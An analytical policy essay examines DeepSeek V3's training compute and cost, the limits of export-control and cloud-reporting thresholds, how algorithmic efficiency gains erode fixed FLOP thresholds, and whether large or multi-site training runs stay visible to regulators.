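DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. The company's well-known figure of about $5.6 million is that total multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so it covers one successful run rather than the full cost of developing V3.

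DeepSeek's run achieved about 35 per cent of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. But it did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and it achieved only about 17 per cent of that peak. A provider that had assumed 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the run's computation by a factor of 2.3.

No American provider could have made the estimate. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and could legally sell it there until October 2023. The choice of chip is good evidence that the cluster was in China, where DeepSeek and High-Flyer ran their own machines. The $2 rental price was only a way of expressing the cost. Nvidia had the most relevant records of any American company, but it could have known at most that somebody in China had bought H800s at least 14 months before the model came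 out.

DeepSeek's training run failed two of the conditions for early warning. DeepSeek did not rent its chips from a company under American jurisdiction, so no such company had a training run to recognise or report. The 2023 executive order would not have helped even if DeepSeek had rented the chips from Amazon, because the run used about 3 per cent of the order's computing threshold. The order's successor, the November 2026 licensing rule, is more likely to cover this sort of customer. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips have about 2.7 times the computing power that the rule allows a data centre abroad to provide to Chinese companies without a licence. But the rule applies only if DeepSeek rents computing power abroad.

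### The hardware behind V4

The hardware behind V4, the generation of models DeepSeek released in 2026, is much less certain. Will DePue claims that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, but the claim doesn't establish how many it used, where they were or who owned them.

Each possible answer has different consequences for early warning. If DeepSeek rented Blackwells in South-East Asia, a data-centre operator had records of the customer, and since November 2026 such an operator may need a licence to continue. If smugglers brought the chips into China, no foreign operator had records. The scale of smuggling makes that route plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China.

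A third possibility is that DeepSeek used Chinese chips for some or all of the work. Neither American export licences nor Nvidia's sales records would cover that work. A company can also train a model on Nvidia hardware and later adapt it to run on Chinese chips, so a model that works well on Chinese chips is not evidence that the company trained it on them.

### How a fixed threshold ages

DeepSeek-V3 was far better than Falcon 180B, which came out 15 months earlier and took slightly more compute to train. DeepSeek had better methods and data, and V3 used only some of its parameters for each token. The faster such improvements come, the sooner a threshold fixed in FLOP goes out of date.

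Suppose a particular result requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the compute needed to repeat it falls by a factor of three each year. Two years later it requires

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the annual factor is six, it requires only

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is less than DeepSeek used for V3.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from five months to 14, or from a factor of about 5.3 a year down to 1.8. The table shows the effect of this uncertainty after two years. The last column is the time that V3's cluster would need for the run at the speed it achieved in 2024.

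| Annual gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5 years |
| 1.8 times | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 months |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6–7 weeks |

A developer with this cluster could not sensibly attempt the run today. After two years at the slowest rate, the developer probably still wouldn't attempt it, but after two years at the fastest rate, it could finish the run in less time than DeepSeek spent on V3.

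The estimate has other weaknesses that the interval doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, which is related to the abilities governments care about but not the same. Some new methods help large models more than small ones, so a gain measured at one scale may not apply at another. Progress is also uneven, so an average over a decade is a poor guide to any particular two years. Developers can also make faster gains by training on a stronger model's answers, which makes their own run cheaper but depends on somebody else having already paid for the stronger model.

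The November rule's threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, even though it is based on chip speed. A Chinese company renting exactly 12 million TPP can use about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If methods improve threefold each year, the same rental in two years will achieve what takes about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP now.

### Whether the largest runs stay visible

Supporters of compute monitoring can reply that efficiency helps the leaders too. A company that learns to get three times as much from each chip usually trains a better model rather than buying a third as many chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that leading systems' compute grew 350 million-fold over thirteen years, which works out at about 4.5 times a year, faster than the central estimate for efficiency gains. If that continued for two years, a leader that uses 10²⁶ FLOP today would use about 2 × 10²⁷, well above a threshold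 of 10²⁶.

At the rates above, the leader's new run would be about 185 times the size of the run a follower needed to repeat the leader's old result. Officials watching the leader would know from its release roughly what followers would later achieve, but not which follower would get there first.

The leaders' growth may not continue either, partly because electricity is limited. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the American grid, and cites a forecast that global demand from data centres could exceed available grid capacity by more than 250 GW by 2030. If the largest runs stop growing quickly while methods keep improving, more developers will be able to match them.

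Governments can find the largest training clusters without a cloud company's help. A gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi needs power stations and thousands of builders, and so far such projects have been announced in press releases. A similar cluster in China would be hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images don't show which customer is using the chips this month, whether the job is training, or how much of it is finished. The company renting out the chips would have that information.

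### Training across many sites

Even the size of a building becomes less useful for monitoring if a developer spreads one training run over several buildings. Researchers have been working on methods in which the sites combine their results less often than the chips in a single cluster do. This reduces the traffic between sites, but it usually makes training somewhat less efficient or the model somewhat worse.

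A developer could also divide the records of such a run by using sites with different operators. If five operators each supplied a fifth of the compute, each would have an accurate bill for its own share, but someone would have to combine all five bills to find the total. The sites would still have to communicate for weeks, so an operator might notice regular large transfers to the same few addresses, but it would need to know what was at those addresses to interpret the transfers.

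The UAE is considering smaller data centre sites because a single large one is an easy target for missiles, not because it wants to evade monitoring. The National notes that splitting clusters can reduce their performance. If engineers in Abu Dhabi find ways to recover that performance, a developer elsewhere could use the same methods to keep each of its cloud rentals small.
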